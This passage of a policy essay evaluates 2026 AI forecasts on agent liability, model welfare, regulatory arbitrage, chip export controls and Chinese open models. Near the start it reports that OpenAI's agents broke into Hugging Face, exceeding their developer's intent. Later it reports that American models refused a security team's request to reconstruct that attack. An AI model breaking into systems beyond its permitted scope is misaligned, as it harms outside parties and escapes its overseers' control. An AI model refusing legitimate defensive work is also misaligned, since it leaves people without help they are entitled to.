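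The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot," fits the prediction better than either of Duffy's own examples. The o1 tests took place in artificial settings and hurt nobody, and the Chinese operation had human attackers who wanted it to succeed. At Hugging Face, the agents harmed an outside company while pursuing something their developer had apparently not intended.

It is still one incident, however many agents took part. Duffy's claim was about how common such cases would become, and testing it properly would require comparing the number of incidents with the amount of work that agents do. Agents do far more work than they did in 2025, so the number of incidents could rise even if each agent became more reliable. For a regulator or a victim, though, the total probably matters more than the rate.

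### Who is responsible?

Duffy's forecast of a possible "banner year" for lawsuits and bills on the legal status of AI agents covered only the United States. She noted that other societies approach the question through collective or spiritual ideas rather than through consciousness.

The Hugging Face case shows how one American state has handled the question of responsibility for AI agents. California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the central allegation, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On that theory, the agents have no more legal status than a badly maintained machine, and their autonomy counts against the company, which should have planned for it.

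Companies have occasionally argued the opposite. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger about fares. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from using a similar defense, that the system caused the harm autonomously.

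Other new laws assume human responsibility and specify how to divide it. Colorado's replacement law sets out how to allocate fault between a tool's developer and the company that uses it when someone sues for discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly. California's amended transparency act similarly divides responsibility between model developers and their licensees. A developer that learns a licensee has altered a model so that it breaks the rules has 72 hours to cut the licensee off or send it a formal notice, according to Morrison Foerster. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it.

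There is a respectable case for going further and giving AI agents some form of legal personhood. Corporations are legal persons partly because it is useful to have something that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. An AI agent with its own assets or insurance could compensate victims when nobody can trace the harm to a particular human mistake. The European Parliament suggested a similar status for advanced robots in 2017. The usual objection is that developers would shield themselves from liability by putting a little money into the agent and leaving victims with nothing else to claim. The existing rules seem good enough as long as a solvent company stands behind every agent. They would work less well for an agent that an anonymous user runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

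American legislators who have addressed AI personhood directly have mostly wanted to rule it out. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and an Ohio bill from 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or marrying. Bills like these count toward Duffy's prediction, and fifty legislatures may have produced enough of them in 2026 to make it a banner year by number of bills. The suits against OpenAI, the most prominent litigation of 2026, do not count because they concern only the company's liability. If she expected a serious contest over whether AI can be a person, those suits did not provide one.

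### Model welfare

Duffy's boldest prediction was that model welfare would be to 2026 what artificial general intelligence had been to 2025. The best evidence for it came in October, when Anthropic announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reports in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026).

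Suleyman later went further and called the protection of model welfare "very dangerous," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a serious objection to some ways of training a model, but it applies only loosely to a rule about how customers behave. As a precaution, the ban places little burden on users, since very few need to be cruel to a chatbot for hours.

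The public dispute between two of the most important companies in the field was real, and it grew as Duffy had predicted, but it was not new. Anthropic had started a research program on model welfare in April 2025 and had let some of its models end abusive conversations that August, the same month Suleyman published an essay against building AI that seems conscious.

It probably did not grow nearly enough. In 2025, artificial general intelligence was the declared goal of several of the largest AI companies and one reason investors gave them enormous sums. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft even mentioned it, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any claim to have reached it. The most concrete result of the 2026 debate about model welfare was a usage policy that most of Anthropic's customers will never notice.

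## Competition between states: regulation, chips and open models

In one short paragraph of her 2026 essay, Duffy writes that major powers may disagree on whether an AI system can bear legal responsibility. Governments with permissive rules could then attract investment in AI agents, as offshore financial centers attract capital. China's state-centered model might also suit the deployment of autonomous systems better than the EU's rights-based one, which would give Beijing more influence over how other countries use AI.

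There is a good case that a government could attract companies that run AI agents by capping their liability. Courts have barely begun to rule on these liabilities, so nobody can estimate them and insurers struggle to price the risk. A cap would remove that risk, and software is easier to move across borders than a factory.

Duffy makes no forecast about chips or open-weight models, but her colleagues in the collection do. Most of them think something other than law will decide the competition between states.

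### Offers to AI companies

In 2026, several governments tried to benefit from regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving business to the place with the most favorable rules. In May, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a draft law on AI-run companies (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). His government hopes these "non-human corporations" will attract foreign investors (The News International, *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company*, 2026). Under a Delaware proposal, a supervised trial scheme would let an AI agent have its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). In October, the head of Dubai's financial center said it was building the first jurisdiction for humans, AI agents and robots (Al Bayan, *دبي تبني أول ولاية قضائية تجمع البشر ووكلاء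 الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات*, 2026).

All three were plans when they were announced. They are good evidence that governments expect arbitrage, but it takes customers as well as offers.

None of the three places is a major power, and the major powers do not seem to have split on the question. Forkast reports that an American appeals court held in August that AI agents are tools, not persons, under the main federal hacking law. Duffy's argument doesn't really need the major powers to disagree, since the Cayman Islands became a financial center without being a major power.

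### Does AI investment follow liability rules?

Most of the money is going into data centers, and there the analogy with offshore finance is weak. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, modeled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, they estimated these losses:

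| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Speed therefore matters most. A typical project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, where the grid is congested. These baseline figures exclude the war in Iran, which could slow projects in the Emirates. South Korea seems to have drawn the same conclusion about speed, since its planned AI zones would offer quicker permits, power and water, according to Anadolu Agency's *Güney Kore, yapay zeka yatırım projeleri için ülkede özel bölgeler belirlemeyi planlıyor*.

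The model's inputs don't include liability for what an AI system does, so its results can't show that liability has no effect. The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing even though its state attorneys general are suing a leading AI company, which is a better reason to doubt that liability has an effect. Developers evidently put up with a lot of legal risk to get power, chips and capital.

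The analogy works better for legal registration. A hedge fund can register in the Caribbean while its managers stay in New York, and the owner of an AI agent could similarly register it in Buenos Aires, rent chips in Texas and serve customers in Spain. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their business among many with little capital in each (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Registering in one country and operating in others makes arbitrage easy, but the host country may get filing fees and very few engineers.

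The customers' governments can also respond. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes a game in which a government regulates and companies either comply or try to evade the rules. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its rules across borders, and some companies may leave the market. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell into the EU. Governments eventually responded to offshore finance in a similar way, when more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax.

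A researcher could test Duffy's forecast by tracking where companies that run agents register, hire and buy computing power before and after a law like Argentina's takes effect. If companies moved only their registrations, Duffy would be right about arbitrage but wrong about investment.

### China and Europe

The best argument for Duffy's claim about China is that a government can push for agents everywhere when few courts or privacy regulators are able to block it. China's national "AI+" initiative and local policies already encourage one-person businesses that rely on AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026).

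However, 2026 was a poor year for testing this, because the EU postponed the rules that were expected to slow it down. The EU also has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts China's share at 15 percent in May 2025. If Chinese companies deploy more agents than European ones, access to chips and grid connections might explain the gap just as well as law does.

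The term "state-centered" is also only partly accurate. In the CFR collection, Segal describes private companies as the main drivers of China's AI economy and warns that AI development there has no single story. A fair test would compare the same use of agents, such as in customs offices or hospitals, in Chinese provinces and European countries with similar access to computing power.

### McGuire on export controls

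Chris McGuire thinks computing power is becoming the world's most important strategic asset. He calls export controls on advanced AI chips the only American tool that can slow China's AI development, and credits them with a seven-month American lead. In January he warned that a decision to allow more powerful chips into China could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years, and he predicted growing pressure to reverse the decision.

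McGuire's argument is strong because every other part of AI, including research, training and running agents day to day, needs chips, and China can't make enough of them. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Satellite images support him. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the cooling equipment visible at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power capacity, then combined this with chip sales data to estimate how many chips it holds. They estimate that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,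 and the top of the range is only about 12 percent. The Huawei site is probably one of the largest in China.

Estimates of the two countries' total compute vary more. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has about seven times as much as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Production figures make the gap look wider because Chinese companies also use foreign chips, including many that they rent abroad. Rented capacity alone was equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, according to the *South China Morning Post*, as cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If that is right, Chinese companies were renting about twelve times as much compute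 as Huawei had at Horinger.

The American rule that took effect on November 19 targets these rentals. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule's weak point is that it depends on what suppliers know, and Chinese customers can hide behind intermediaries.

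The rental rule confirms McGuire's forecast of pressure to tighten controls, but it doesn't show that controls work. He put the American lead at seven months in January, and Wang put it at six to nine months in November. Controls may have stopped China from catching up, or a sevenfold advantage in compute may make surprisingly little difference. If Chinese models fall further behind once the rule is in force, McGuire will have much better evidence that controls work.

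### Two ways around the controls

Chinese developers can learn from American models without owning American chips by using distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

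Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The published projects show that distillation is common, but not how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from it. The best test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results.

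If the official is right, McGuire is wrong to call export controls the only tool, because American companies could also slow China by guarding access to their models. But distillation still needs compute, and it can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do. The Shanghai researchers worried that distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The other way around the controls is to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run some popular models but are only beginning to be used for training. Training a model is harder than running a finished one, so it would be a stronger test of the chips.

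China's supply of AI chips will remain a problem either way. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory of this kind as China can supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Horowitz on adoption and foreign markets

Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine. On this view, a country gains more from using AI across its economy and armed forces than from a few months' lead at the frontier. He expected American and Chinese companies to compete harder for foreign markets in 2026 and thought large binding agreements on AI governance were unlikely.

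Foreign policy experts mostly share his pessimism about agreements. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80 percent of respondents to a CFR survey expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035. The survey ran from April to June and recruited members of CFR and of a network of partner institutes. Because 84 percent of respondents were based in North America, this is mostly an American view.

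Horowitz also described the Pentagon as mostly still experimenting with AI. By June, the American military had confirmed using AI in at least two operations, in Venezuela and Iran, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). He may have underestimated how quickly AI would reach the battlefield, though two operations don't show that the whole department has adopted it. Spending on systems in regular use would be better evidence of how widely it has.

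His concern for foreign markets conflicts with McGuire's policy. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States wants to sell but American officials fear diversion to China. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule therefore favors American-owned data centers over local ones, which may annoy governments that want to control their own AI. For now, Huawei has too few chips to take full advantage of this.

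### Segal on Chinese open models

China can still offer those countries free models. Adam Segal expects adoption to depend mostly on individual companies. Whatever Washington or Beijing prefers, a bank in Jakarta will ask whether a model works with its payment, identification and security systems and meets local privacy law.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US company's security team asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused. According to Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, the team then installed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because it could run the model on its own machines and control it.

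Broader data point the same way but are hard to interpret. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face, slightly ahead of American ones, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. But a download counts the same whether someone tests the model once and deletes it or uses it to serve millions of people. Segal's point would be easier to judge with figures on how much paid work companies give to each model, by country, and surveys of why they chose it.

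### Brandt on the "race"

Jessica Brandt sees several AI races rather than one, including contests over the most advanced models, the use of AI in national security, and international norms. She compares them to a decathlon. A country could lead in one and trail in another. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports her view, finding that industry constraints and government priorities have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress.

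A large lead in chips could carry over into several of Brandt's contests, because compute helps a country build better models and run more agents in its offices and armed forces. The decathlon comparison leaves out this link, since a decathlon's events are scored separately. A chip lead would probably help least with norms, which depend more on diplomacy. If the American advantage in compute keeps growing while China gains ground in military adoption or foreign markets, Brandt will have been right to treat the contests separately.

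### Rules, compute or adoption

The CFR survey helps explain why the fellows disagree. Forty-six percent of respondents expected a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54 percent expected dozens, with very few in between. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal attribute the split to different views of the technology. One group expects more computing power to keep producing better models, which would keep leading models expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs that make them small and cheap.

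If frontier models stay expensive, chips, McGuire's subject, matter most. If good models become cheap, nearly every country will have them, and Horowitz's and Segal's questions about who uses them become more important. Duffy's argument is also strongest in that case, because the law might then be one of the main things holding agents back in some countries but not others. In 2026 compute was still scarce, especially in China, so a permissive law could do little for a company that couldn't get enough chips to run its agents.

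### The Atlantic Council's forecasts

Eight experts at the Atlantic Council published their own predictions at about the same time in *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026). They pay more attention to infrastructure than to legal responsibility for AI agents, which none of them discusses. Several expect countries to seek control over their own chips, data centers and models. Tess deBlanc-Knowles predicted that Washington would push exports of American AI technology and that China's lead in open models could help it win foreign customers. The November rule complicates the first prediction, since Washington ended the year restricting some of the exports it had set out to promote.

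Konstantinos Komaitis comes closest to Duffy's subject. Duffy worried about what permissive governments would do "while democracies deliberate." Komaitis expected that deliberation to go global through new United Nations forums, which would produce voluntary principles but leave the American, European and Chinese approaches largely intact and the main disagreements unresolved.
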